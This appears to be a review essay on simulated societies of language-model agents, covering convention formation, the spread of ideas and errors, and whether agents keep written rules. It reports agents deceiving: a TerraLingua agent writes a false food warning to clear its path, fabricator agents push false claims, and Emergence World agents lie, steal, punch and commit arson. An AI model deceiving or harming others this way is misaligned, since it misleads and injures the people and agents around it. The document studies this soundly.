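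Two of those memories differ only in that the letters M and Q are swapped. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next with probability 0.848. A neutral agent with the swapped memory would choose Q with the same probability, but the measured probability is 0.451. Such differences build up because agents that have played more rounds choose M more often, and their partners then match them. The version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning also developed a bias between two random strings, so training for helpfulness is probably not the cause.

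These figures show that the claim that single agents have no bias holds only when their record is empty. An agent given a prepared record of two mismatches is biased even when alone. The bias comes from the model, and interaction produces the records that reveal it. Even so, the outcome would be hard to predict from the model alone. As Ashery and colleagues point out, the probabilities after one round favor Q very slightly, and a correct prediction requires knowing which memories occur during play.

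A few agents committed to an alternative can sometimes also overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2 percent (a single Llama 3 agent among 48, promoting the letter M) to 67 percent. Earlier experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25 percent. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the letter Q drifted to M without any committed agents. No single threshold applies to language-model agents in general, because it depends heavily on the model and on which letter the group already uses.

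### Whether the models already knew the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this is spontaneous. Their main argument runs roughly like this:

1. The research literature on coordination games is probably in the models' training data.
2. A model that recognizes such a game knows that players should repeat a successful choice and that they usually converge.
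3. Agents that act on this knowledge would converge.
4. The observed convergence is therefore no evidence that agents worked out a convention among themselves.

To support the second premise, they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Fewer predicted how the game would converge.

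In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) dispute the step from the second premise to the third. The prompt mentions only Player 1 and Player 2, and when they asked models whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. A model that believes this should keep the first name that works. In a group, different pairs would then settle on different names, and the group would never agree. An agent also cannot learn from the literature which name will win when the names are interchangeable. Nor does a memorized script explain why a committed minority can overturn an established name.

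The reply seems right about the letter but less convincing about the strategy. Staying after a match and switching after a mismatch is an ordinary way to play, and a model could well have learned it from text. On this reading, the designers wrote the reward and the list of letters, the strategy came from the model, and the agents' meetings decided which letter won, though the model's bias toward certain letters influenced the outcome. By the strict definition, only the choice of letter is emergent. Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge could spoil other experiments. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, most models' output described their play as drawing on the published research.

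Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which makes later matches more likely. Ashery and colleagues reply that this is a standard part of the naming game and treats all names alike. In two studies from 2026 that address the objection more directly, agents choose from all the names every time, and many groups still agree.

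### Networks, memory and cliques

In the experiments above, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 agents on fixed networks in which each had three neighbors. They call four of the eight networks decentralized because these have short paths between any two agents and little clustering. They call the other four, which have tighter clusters or longer paths, centralized. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered 2, 5 or 10 rounds. Each of the 432 runs had 1,600 pairings. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model showed no significant preference for any letter.

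| Network | Memory | Share of pairs matching at the end | Pairings until the run settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 rounds | 0.996 | 419 |
| Decentralized | 10 rounds | 0.852 | 615 |
| Centralized | 2 rounds | 0.942 | 926 |
| Centralized | 10 rounds | 0.891 | 190 |

A run has settled when the number of letters in use no longer rises noticeably above its final level, which can be more than one. The 190 pairings in the last row are therefore not really a success. Agents with long memories quickly agreed within their clusters, but different clusters often chose different letters and kept them. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network.

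Most neighbors can therefore coordinate well in a society that has no common convention. Agents that link two clusters matched less often than others in all eight networks, probably because each cluster kept teaching them a different letter. Long memory made this worse, since these agents retained more of the conflicting evidence.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested which rule best described the agents' choices. The better of two candidates was fictitious play, in which an agent assumes that future partners will behave like remembered ones. If b is the share of remembered partners that chose a letter, then

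expected points = 100b − 50(1 − b)

With three Ms and two Qs in memory, M has an expected payoff of 40 points and Q has one of 10, so the agent plays M. A rule in which agents favor letters that have paid off for them before fit less well. But the system prompt included an instruction to use their history to decide which letter was "most likely to result in a success". Predicting the partner's choice is close to following that instruction, so the prompt may partly explain the finding.

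*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) studies networks that change as the agents play. Groups of ten agents chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. When agents had random partners and no record of past rounds, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. At the end of those runs, 21 to 26 percent of pairs gave the same label, depending on the model, compared with the 10 percent expected from uniformly random choices. The difference is a fair measure of shared habit, but this level of agreement is far short of a convention.

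With a record of 3 or 10 rounds, every run reached agreement at some point, but some later lost it. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 ended in agreement in all 18 of their runs, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so in only 6. Size alone evidently doesn't explain how well a model maintains a convention.

The researchers then had the software pair agents whose label preferences had been similar in the previous round, roughly as when people talk mostly to those who already agree with them. Under this rule, groups that mixed four models ended in agreement in 21 of 189 runs. That rose to 31 when the same agents took part in each round but met random partners, and to 78 when the software also chose the participants at random, with the number of conversations unchanged. Pairing similar agents therefore hindered agreement by keeping cliques apart, but a larger obstacle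 was that some agents went without any partner for long stretches.

However, some groups that mixed models stayed divided even though their members met often, while the same models agreed readily in single-model groups. This could matter for live projects such as AI Village, where agents from several companies work side by side.

### Norms that begin in an agent's description

A norm would require an agent that objects to what another has done. In a naming game, no player thinks that anyone ought to say M. The prompt includes a warning that players who differ will be "PUNISHED", but it is the software that deducts points, and it does so from both players.

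*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* simulates a town of ten agents, including one named Isabella who stops customers from smoking. Its architecture is called CRSEC, after its modules for creation and representation, spreading, evaluation and compliance. Some of the agents are norm entrepreneurs, a term from legal scholarship for people who try to get others to adopt their own standards. In CRSEC, a norm entrepreneur starts with personal norms and wants to influence others to adopt them. To create these norms, the software gives a language model the agent's description and asks for norms that fit. It then stores them in the agent's personal norm database. Ordinary agents have their own norm databases too.

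Much of the result is therefore set before any agent speaks. The designers wrote the description that the norm comes from, and they built in both the wish to spread it and a place for every listener to store it. The design leaves open which ordinary agents adopt a norm, how fast it spreads, and what happens when two norms conflict. Those parts can be emergent in the strict sense, much as the spread of the party invitation was in Smallville.

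Smoking also makes the result hard to interpret because the model is probably already biased against it indoors. An ordinary agent that objects to a smoker may have learned this from Isabella or from its training data, just as a group may settle on A without discussion having any effect. Asking ordinary agents about smoking before they meet her would help separate the two. A more revealing experiment would give Isabella a rule that individual agents neither favor nor oppose, such as that customers must greet the cook before they order, and give her the opposite rule in another run.

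The architecture treats a personal norm as social once other members of the group have widely adopted it. Under Bicchieri's stricter definition, agents must also follow the rule partly because they believe others expect them to. Good evidence of such a norm would be a customer who puts out a cigarette when a third agent walks in, even though neither agent's description mentions smoking. If the town also kept the rule after Isabella had left, it would be hard to attribute the rule to her persona alone.

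A norm entrepreneur is in effect a committed agent with a persona. The naming game shows the influence of such agents more clearly, because the alternatives are equally good and researchers can count how many committed agents are needed to change the convention. But agents lose nothing by switching letters, so the game doesn't capture the resistance of someone with a reason not to change, such as a smoker.

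### From a matching game to an open-ended society

The naming game gives agents 100 points for matching, a short list of options, and a record of only earlier rounds of the same game. Agents in a town get no such reward for doing what their neighbors do. One could reasonably object that the game's conditions produce most of the agreement, and that groups that agree under them may agree on nothing elsewhere.

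The objection holds for the speed of agreement. Fifteen population rounds have no counterpart in Smallville, where an agent might pass a whole day without facing the same choice twice. The thresholds for committed minorities don't transfer either, since they already vary greatly within the game. The findings are also limited by the models used. Even the 2026 studies ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and on open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, all well behind the strongest systems of that year. When asked about the game, the more capable models tested by Ashery and colleagues answered that the best strategy would be different in a population. Agents built on such models might play differently once they detected signs that their partners were changing.

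The dependence on memory and contact is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't rely on the points. An agent cannot follow a precedent that its software leaves out of the prompt. Smallville's retrieval formula gives everyday events low importance, which may make small customs harder to establish there than in a game where the last five rounds are always in the prompt. Agents that mostly meet the same few others will probably develop local customs before general ones, if they develop any.

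The finding that agents already prefer the letter A probably carries over best to simulated towns. Options in a town are rarely interchangeable, and a model's training data includes a great deal about where people eat lunch and how they greet each other. The more meaning a choice has, the more likely it is that agents already share a preference, and the less their agreement reveals about their influence on one another. A researcher looking for a convention in a town would do well to study choices with little meaning, such as which of two equally good benches agents use for meetings, and to run the simulation several times to see whether the bench changes.

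## How ideas, habits and errors spread

When a religion, a taste for pranks or a false belief becomes common in an agent society, later agents may have got it from earlier ones, or agents that run on the same model may have come up with it separately. Observers often say that it "spread", which implies the first explanation, but a chart of rising mentions would look much the same in both cases.

### Transmission and common cause

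Cultural transmission happens when an agent picks up an idea, a habit or a piece of information from another agent and passes it on. Agents can also say or do the same thing without transmission, because of a common cause such as a shared model, prompt or setting. On live networks such as Moltbook, where religions and fashions have appeared, instructions from human owners are another possible common cause.

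In *TerraLingua*, the grid world in which agents leave texts behind, an agent announced at step 0 that it was "here to explore and cooperate", and a newborn agent used the same words in a note from step 1. The newborn may have copied the phrase, but the two agents could also have arrived at it independently, because the standard prompt lists exploring and cooperating among the things an agent might choose to do.

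An obvious way to check whether an idea spread is to see whether each agent encountered it before adopting it. In Smallville, the researchers could trace knowledge of the Valentine's party to a conversation in each agent's memory. This is convincing evidence for a party no agent could have guessed, but weaker evidence for things agents tend to say anyway. Suppose 33 agents live within earshot of one another, and each has a 20 percent chance of bringing up gardening unprompted. About seven will do so, and all but the first will have already heard someone else mention it. The records would then contain six apparent cases of transmission, even though none occurred.

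It is therefore more informative to compare exposed agents with similar agents that had no contact with the idea:

effect of exposure = share adopting after exposure − share adopting without exposure

In the gardening example, both shares are 20 percent, so the effect is zero. Mixing models also helps, because agents on different models share fewer habits. If an agent starts using a phrase typical of another model after meeting an agent that runs on that model, copying is a likely explanation.

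Evidence that something spread from one agent to another is particularly good when the receiving agent could not have produced it alone, because having the same underlying model doesn't explain why both agents have it. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents invented varied languages. New agents could learn some of these languages, including agents that were unable to construct them alone.

### Priests and pranksters in Minecraft

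The largest run that Altera's researchers analyzed in *Project Sid* put 500 agents in one Minecraft world for two and a half hours. Six towns had about 33 agents each, and the other 300 or so started in the countryside. A language model wrote the agents' personalities. Agents started with the towns' names and locations in memory and could travel between towns.

Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were described as passionate Pastafarians, followers of the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The description also gave these priests a talent for recasting other agents' interests to draw them into the church, and a determination to reach as many agents as possible. Because the doctrine, the missionaries and their zeal were written into the specification, the run could test how the other 480 agents would respond.

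The researchers measured conversion with keywords. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Agents could move up from unconverted to indirect to direct, but never down. The number of converts rose steadily and was still rising after two hours.

Under these rules the number of converts could not have fallen, and it would still have climbed if every agent had taken up the religion for five minutes and then forgotten it. The rules would also count an agent as a direct convert if it told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster, and as an indirect convert if it accepted an invitation to a pasta dinner. A better measure would count agents that brought up the religion with no priest nearby, or that changed what they did because of it. The researchers report that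 some converts kept using the keywords frequently, which is better evidence than the totals.

The evidence that agents picked up the religion from other agents is fairly strong. An agent gathering wood in Minecraft is unlikely to mention the Flying Spaghetti Monster unless another agent has, and the researchers recorded when each convert first heard a keyword. It is less clear how often converts passed the religion on. The researchers write that both priests and converts carried it to other towns, but they don't say how many agents first heard of it from a convert. If nearly all of them heard of it from the 20 priests, the run is more an example of priests broadcasting a religion than of the religion spreading through a population. There was also only one run, with no comparison run without priests to measure how often agents mention pasta anyway.

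No designer asked for the other topics, so they could be emergent in the strict sense, but the evidence that agents got them from one another is weak. The researchers had a language model summarize what the agents were doing into a list of topics, and then counted keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". They describe the source as the agents' conversations in one place and as the agents' goals in another, which matters because an agent can have a goal that it never mentions to anyone.

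Eco themes were common in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, and topics rose and fell at different times in different towns. Since all the agents had the same architecture, these differences could reflect local culture, but they could also come from the settings and personalities the agents were given. The agents' memories described Woodhaven as a village in a forest, and its name suggests trees, so its residents had a reason to talk about sustainability before they met. Each town had only 33 randomly generated personalities, so a few agents inclined to play pranks could account for much of the pranking in Clearwater. A second run with the same agents in different towns would show whether the topics stay with the place or follow the agents.

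Rural agents produced fewer of these topics per head than agents in towns. The researchers take this as a sign that ideas need a certain density of contact to spread. However, an agent with nobody nearby also has fewer chances to speak and little reason to plan a dance party, so the difference could appear even if ideas did not spread between agents.

The 13 topics also suggest a common cause. They include talent shows, volunteer programs, town halls and meditation circles, which is roughly what a helpful model would propose if asked how to liven up a village. Two topics concern pasta, so the seeded religion reappears among the supposedly spontaneous ideas. Another, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is an error in which agents rely too heavily on one resource. Agents that share a model and a game could easily make the same error without copying one another.

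### Texts that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua*, published in March 2026, includes comparisons that the Minecraft run lacks. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. An agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can look for food, give energy to a neighbor or steal energy from one, broadcast messages to nearby agents, and use energy to create an offspring with a slightly altered copy of its personality. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from 2025 that is far weaker than the best models of 2026.

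Agents can also create artifacts, which are short texts with a name and a place on the grid. When an agent steps onto an artifact's cell or carries the artifact, the text appears in its prompt and the agent can revise it. A run can last 3,000 steps, so for anything to survive long, agents must pass it on through messages or artifacts, or keep reinventing it.

The researchers compared eight conditions, running each five times. In the standard condition, called Core, food is scarce and agents see only the current step, their last action and a short memory note they wrote to themselves. The table gives averages for Core and four other conditions.

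| Condition | Difference from Core | Length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain of artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Inert | Agents cannot see artifacts once made | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| No Motivation | No encouragement to choose goals and explore | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Long Memory | Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Abundance | Agents see the last 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

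In the remaining conditions, agents had no personalities, lost energy for each artifact, or were told to be creative. Agents told to be creative made 9.62 artifacts each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average.

Each chain in the last column is a series of artifacts in which each one builds on the one before. To find the chains, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine what each agent had seen and remembered when it wrote an artifact, and judge which earlier artifacts had influenced the new one.

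Core and Inert make the most useful comparison for transmission. Inert had by far the shortest chains, even though it had the longest runs and so the most time for long chains to form. This is good evidence that agents in Core built on artifacts they had read. Inert's 51 is still surprisingly high for agents that could not see any artifacts. Some of those links may be real, since agents could still describe their artifacts in messages or continue their own earlier work from memory. In other cases the annotator may have mistaken similar texts for related ones. Core's 175 probably includes some such links too, so the difference between the conditions is more reliable than either number.

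The researchers conclude that longer memory did not improve cultural development, because populations with it died sooner and agents made fewer artifacts. Yet Long Memory had the longest chains, even though its runs were less than half as long as Core's. Its agents seem to have built on earlier texts readily before they died out.

Individual artifacts can also provide evidence of copying. Around step 2,700 of one run, several artifacts say in nearly the same words that entities should "seek their own goals and collaborate freely". The first half echoes the prompt, which tells agents they are free to choose their own goals. But this otherwise English series also contains a Chinese phrase about freedom from orders, which no prompt accounts for. Scholars who compare manuscripts use such shared oddities to work out which copy derives from which. Habits can also spread through objects that agents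 leave behind. One agent left path markers to find its own way around the grid, and others later used them to find food.

Ideas do not necessarily improve as they pass down a long chain of agents. *Language and Experience* (2025) tests this more directly by measuring scores in ten video games. Over ten generations, each agent played for two lives and wrote advice for the next agent. Scores rose across generations in every game that the first agents had not already mastered. In two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, which the researchers attribute partly to each agent having only one teacher.

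### How an AI annotator counted norms and communities

A run of *TerraLingua* produces far more text than people could easily read, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs and attach tags from a fixed list. Before Claude tagged groups, software sorted the agents into communities by adding up their contacts, weighted by type: 0.1 for seeing each other, 0.5 for a message, 1 for a gift or theft of energy, 5 for an exchange of artifacts, and 10 for being parent and child.

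Inert had 16.6 communities on average, the most of any condition, and the researchers conclude that shared artifacts support larger and more cohesive communities. The counting method may explain part of this result. Agents that cannot see artifacts have little chance to exchange them, so they miss links worth 5 points and would look less connected even if they were just as sociable. Inert's populations also lasted longest, which may have raised its count because agents that live a thousand steps apart cannot meet.

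A similar problem affects the finding that 41 percent of agents inside a community read its artifacts, compared with 6 percent of those outside. Two agents are more likely to be grouped into the same community if they have exchanged an artifact.

The tag for cultural norms covers any shared rules or standards of behavior, which is much broader than Bicchieri's definition. It was most frequent in Inert, at 0.63 per community. The researchers infer that agents can pass on norms by talking, but that such norms don't last without artifacts. The first inference is plausible, but the tag count is poor evidence for the second because it doesn't measure how long a norm lasted.

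The norm tags also went through fewer checks than most other tags. For events and behaviors, such as a theft or repeated punishment, the annotator had to quote the logs exactly, and a second prompt contained instructions to audit each tag. Norms belonged to a separate class, emergent phenomena, for which the annotator only had to add a one-sentence comment. The audit prompt does not cover this class.

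The effect of scarcity is also unclear. Communities in Abundance had the most aggression, and their populations lasted a quarter as long as Core's. The researchers suggest that moderate scarcity encourages agents to cooperate. But agents in Abundance also saw 20 steps of history, so the fair comparison is with Long Memory, where food was scarce. About three quarters of the drop in survival from Core to Abundance was already present in Long Memory. Abundance's chains were about half as long as Long Memory's, but its runs were also little more than half as long. Plentiful food may still make agents more aggressive, although at the level of individual agents the annotator found the most aggression in Inert, where food was scarce.

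### How an error travels

Errors can spread the same way ideas do. An agent invents a fact, its software stores the statement in memory, and the agent repeats it to a neighbor, whose software stores it too. *Project Sid* gives two hypothetical examples. In one, Abby promises Bob a pickaxe. In the other, an agent that is eating nothing is asked what it is eating and answers "a bagel". Once that answer is in its later prompts, the agent stops looking for food.

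Agents could catch both errors by checking the game, because neither the pickaxe nor the bagel exists in it. PIANO's action-awareness module makes this check, and agents with the module collected more kinds of items than agents without it. But Altera's researchers ran that test with agents too far apart to interact. The test shows that the module helps with an agent's own mistakes, but it didn't measure how well the module stops mistakes from spreading.

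Agents in *TerraLingua* made errors of this kind without anyone planting them. At step 23 of one run, an agent created an "Energy Sharing Hub" with the instruction "Activate to transfer 10 energy." Artifacts in this world are only text and cannot transfer anything. The standard prompt may have encouraged the mistake, since it mentions "artifact effects" that agents have yet to discover. The annotator gave the hub 4 out of 5 for novelty, so a false statement went into the data as an innovation. Another agent deliberately wrote a false warning that there was little food in the south. Its recorded reasoning was that others would then stay away and leave it a clear path.

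Repetition can make a false claim look better supported than it is. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agents may read a neighbor's claim as evidence and repeat it, which makes it more credible to the next agent. Two agents that agree then look like independent sources, even if one got the claim from the other. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), however, models chains in which errors can also weaken or disappear as agents pass them on.

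### Measuring the spread of false claims

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false claim spreads among agents. A fabricator, an agent instructed to promote the claim, interacted with five agents that had no such instructions. Each of the 540 claims tested falsely stated that a named thing belonged to some category. In each of ten rounds, agents searched a small simulated web, read their neighbors' latest messages, and accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. They then updated their private memories. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim.

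The researchers also asked each model about every claim without any messages, articles or memories, to find the share that would accept the claim without exposure. The last column of the table is an average over three communication networks.

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
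| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

The models' existing beliefs cannot explain such large differences. A fabricator running on Qwen3-8B also influenced agents on other models, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared model. Still, much of the effect may not come from agents passing claims along a chain. All five agents could find the fabricator's articles, much as every agent in the Smallville rerun read the same news about flu. Acceptance also stayed high when the other agents published nothing.

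Believing several articles about an unfamiliar product may also be reasonable when nothing contradicts them. Yu and colleagues describe a real case from 2026 in which paid services published many articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. In the experiment, Qwen models accepted 98.1 percent of claims about commerce and 72.4 percent of claims about mathematics. But they also accepted 82.4 percent of claims the researchers had classed as impossible, which is harder to justify.

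The network's structure had little effect on how many agents eventually accepted a claim, but it did affect when they accepted it. In the Qwen groups, the last agent to accept a claim did so after an average of 5.07 rounds in fully connected networks and 3.73 in networks of two communities. These averages exclude claims that every agent accepted in the first round. The researchers suggest that agents with more neighbors receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance.

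A fabricator that argues for the same claim every round is more persistent than an agent that makes a single mistake, so these figures probably overstate how far an ordinary error would spread. Yu and colleagues cite a June 2026 study by Becker, Wahle and others in which agents exposed to misinformation could retain it and pass it on even though nobody in the group was trying to mislead them.

False claims also outlasted the agent that introduced them. When the researchers removed the fabricator halfway through, acceptance of the claims five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point in both models they tested. The fabricator's articles were still online, and the other agents still had them in memory.

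Corrections reduced acceptance of the fabricated claims more than warnings did. In groups of Qwen3-8B agents, 84.4 percent accepted the claims when the researchers did not intervene, and 79.7 percent did when reminded to think independently and judge the evidence. Acceptance fell to 57.1 percent when the researchers added articles refuting the claims after the fabricator had left, and to 27.8 percent when they sent a correction directly to every agent.

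## Written rules and whether agents keep them

A written rule is one stated in a text, such as a constitution, that the software shows to agents and that they may be able to amend. Written rules usually reach every agent directly, as the most effective corrections did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

A report that a group of agents "adopted laws" could mean that they obeyed rules someone else wrote, changed those rules, or invented new ones. Obedience is hard to establish because an agent that never hits anyone in a town where hitting is illegal might run on a model that wouldn't have hit anyone anyway. Researchers can test for obedience by changing the rule and seeing whether the behavior changes with it.

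### A tax in Minecraft

In one *Project Sid* experiment, Altera's researchers gave 25 agents, the constituents, a constitution with a 20 percent tax on whatever they were carrying. Three more agents, the influencers, campaigned for or against taxation, and an election manager in a remote spot handled the voting. During each 20-minute run, the software signaled a tax season every two minutes, and agents had 20 seconds to put items into community chests.

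Five minutes into the run, the software prompted constituents and influencers for their views on the constitution. The election manager turned their answers into amendments, and the constituents voted on these at seven minutes. The manager then rewrote the constitution, and all agents received the new version halfway through the run, before five more tax seasons.

Before the amendment, constituents deposited roughly 20 percent of their belongings, as the constitution required, even though the influencers were already campaigning. The researchers included no police because they thought enforcement would be too complex to build. In several runs, an agent working as a guard chose to watch over the chests. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution set the rate at 5 to 10 percent, and average payments fell from 20 percent to 9 percent.

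The researchers also ran the experiment with a frozen constitution, which stayed the same whatever the agents proposed, and with a reduced architecture that lacked the social, goal and grounding modules. They repeated each combination in the table four times.

| Condition | Payments with anti-tax influencers | Payments with pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture, constitution can change | Fell | Rose |
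| Full architecture, constitution frozen | Stayed the same | Stayed the same |
| Reduced architecture, constitution can change | Rose | Rose |

The frozen runs are good evidence that the agents were following the text. Agents in those runs heard the same campaigns for the full 20 minutes and still paid the old rate, so a change of opinion was not enough to change what they paid.

However, this law was easy to keep. The constitution was in the prompt, the software announced when to pay, and a constituent such as Axel, a builder, gave up only a few planks and stones. A rule in a prompt also looks much like an instruction, so the agents probably obeyed it because of their instruction tuning. A tax on food during a shortage would be a harder test, since agents would have a reason to cheat.

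### Where the lower tax rate came from

According to his persona prompt, Thorin, one of the anti-tax influencers, thinks that 20 percent is "incredibly high" and that the rate should be around 5 to 10 percent, which is where the constitution ended up. Lira, a pro-tax influencer, wants at least 25 percent and considers it extremely selfish not to pay. Both are instructed to approach other agents and argue their case.

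The procedure also made an amendment likely. The prompt that collects opinions includes the question "What should change?" and another about what limits the agent. The election manager must draft a few amendments from the answers, so agents would have amendments to vote on even if most of them were content.

The agents determine only whether the constituents go along. Axel's persona concerns building and trade and contains no view on taxes. Groups with pro-tax and anti-tax influencers moved in opposite directions, although they differed only in the influencers. The result therefore came from interaction among the agents, but it is only partly emergent in the strict sense, because the designers wrote both the campaign and the tax rate it aimed for.

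It is also unclear how much the influencers persuaded the constituents. The influencers submitted opinions to the election manager too, so they could get a rate of 5 to 10 percent onto the ballot without convincing anyone. An agreeable model might then vote for any sensible proposal. But the constituents' own comments shifted towards the influencers' side, which suggests that the conversations had some effect. A run in which influencers could submit opinions but not talk to constituents would show how large that effect was.

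The experiment had no run without influencers, so nobody knows how the constituents would have changed the tax on their own. With the reduced architecture, payments rose even when the influencers wanted a cut, possibly because the model tends towards higher taxes when agents have little sense of what others want. But the researchers removed several modules at once, and removing any of them could have caused the rise.

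The researchers supplied the first laws as a step towards societies that write their own, so the experiment did not test whether agents invent laws. They also concede that models trained on human writing cannot show democracy arising from scratch.

### Five towns with the same rules

The agents in *Emergence World* ran for 15 days instead of 20 minutes and could lose much more. Four of the five towns each used a single model. In the fifth, Akkil and colleagues ran three agents on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

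Every agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the agent dies if the level reaches zero. Agents recharge at home by spending compute credits, the town's currency. They start with three credits and can earn more in a contest held every few days, where they pitch their recent achievements and the other agents vote. They can also give credits away or steal them.

The town's constitution starts with five articles, and agents can change it through proposals that 70 percent of them support. The articles require agents to take part in votes and use independent judgment, and to back claims of progress with evidence. Agents stay responsible for what they did under an earlier name or identity, and they earn credits by contributing to the city. None of the five articles forbids violence, theft or arson.

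Those bans are instead in the system prompt, which describes physical violence as criminal and stealing as illegal, and in the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Akkil and colleagues also list deception and hoarding among the prohibited acts, but the prompts they print don't ban either.

The figures below come from one run of each world. The crime counts come from the company's post, where Akkil and colleagues count successful punches, thefts and arsons. The last column gives statements that they confirmed were false by checking the town's records.

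| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | 0 | 0 |

Press reports mostly ranked the models by crime. Angelo (2026) puts Grok's crimes and extinction in the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The headline of the Romanian report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* describes the models slaughtering one another.

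Agents in these towns die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill anyone. Grok's and Gemini's towns both had about 46 crimes a day, Grok's over four days and Gemini's over fifteen, yet all ten Gemini agents survived, so crime alone doesn't explain why Grok's town died out. Crime may have contributed, because a thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and a fire closes a building for four hours, which could keep an agent from recharging at home. The GPT-5-mini agents died with hardly any crime because they neglected the actions they needed to survive.

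The GPT-5-mini agents' town was the second most peaceful, with two crimes in a week. But the agents cast no votes, and the constitution calls non-participation a violation of civic duty, so they all broke that rule.

### What the prompts forbid and encourage

Agents must restore a need called Influence, which drops over time. The system prompt lists ways to do so, such as getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". Its examples of these interactions are punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging. The next sentence in the prompt is a reminder that physical violence is criminal.

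So an agent short of Influence reads in the same paragraph that a punch would help and that it is against the law. According to Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, the 183 crimes in the Grok figures were 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. An assault brings in no credits or energy, but the prompt presents it as a source of Influence.

The role descriptions add more encouragement. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can and turn information into leverage. Anchor is titled the conflict mediator, but its description calls for manufacturing conflict, if necessary through "physical confrontations". In the Grok world, the violence that Akkil and colleagues trace began on the first day, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, threatened and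 then robbed Anchor.

The Claude agents had the same roles and the same paragraph about Influence, and none of them punched anyone. The choice of model clearly made a large difference. But the comparison shows how four models responded to a text that forbids harmful acts while also tempting agents to commit them, so it doesn't show how well they keep a plain rule. The designers say they included the harmful tools to create moral dilemmas, and the description of the arson tool suggests using it if the agent's character is driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos".

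*Emergence World* also had no world without the bans, and it kept the bans the same throughout. The Sid experiment did change the law, and showed that payments followed it. Claude's clean record in *Emergence World* could therefore mean that its agents obeyed the bans, or that they would have avoided hitting people anyway. Rerunning the Claude world without the word "criminal" in the prompt would help show which explanation is right.

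Akkil and colleagues describe the model as the only thing they varied between worlds, but each agent's prompt also names the model that powers its "brain". A model may have learned from its training data what kind of character people associate with Grok or Claude, and could then act like that character. Swapping the names in the prompts would be an easy way to check this.

### Lawmaking in the Claude world

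The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent of them in favor. Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber stamp. The voting procedure may exaggerate the agreement slightly. The proposer counts as a yes vote and a proposal passes automatically after six more, so agents who would have voted no may never have had the chance. Still, the six or so agents who voted on each proposal almost never disagreed, even though the prompt had urged them to weigh pros and cons and "not simply vote 'for' everything".

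Many of the ideas in the 32 new articles were already in the specification, so the articles are weaker evidence that agents invent rules than they appear. Flora proposed one of the first measures, an Inaction Tax that takes credits from stagnant agents, and her role description calls for taxes and an economy that punishes inaction. Another early measure required public research claims to be testable, which extends the existing article about backing claims with evidence. An article on accountability for wagers fits the role of Kade, the risk researcher, whose job is to make public bets.

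The agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, before the town had much history to respond to. The design also rewards lawmaking, since an accepted proposal restores Influence. The agents chose which laws to pass and how to word them, but the impulse to legislate and several of the themes did not originate with them.

It is also unknown whether the Claude agents kept the laws they passed. Akkil and colleagues counted new articles but did not measure compliance, which they describe as a separate question.

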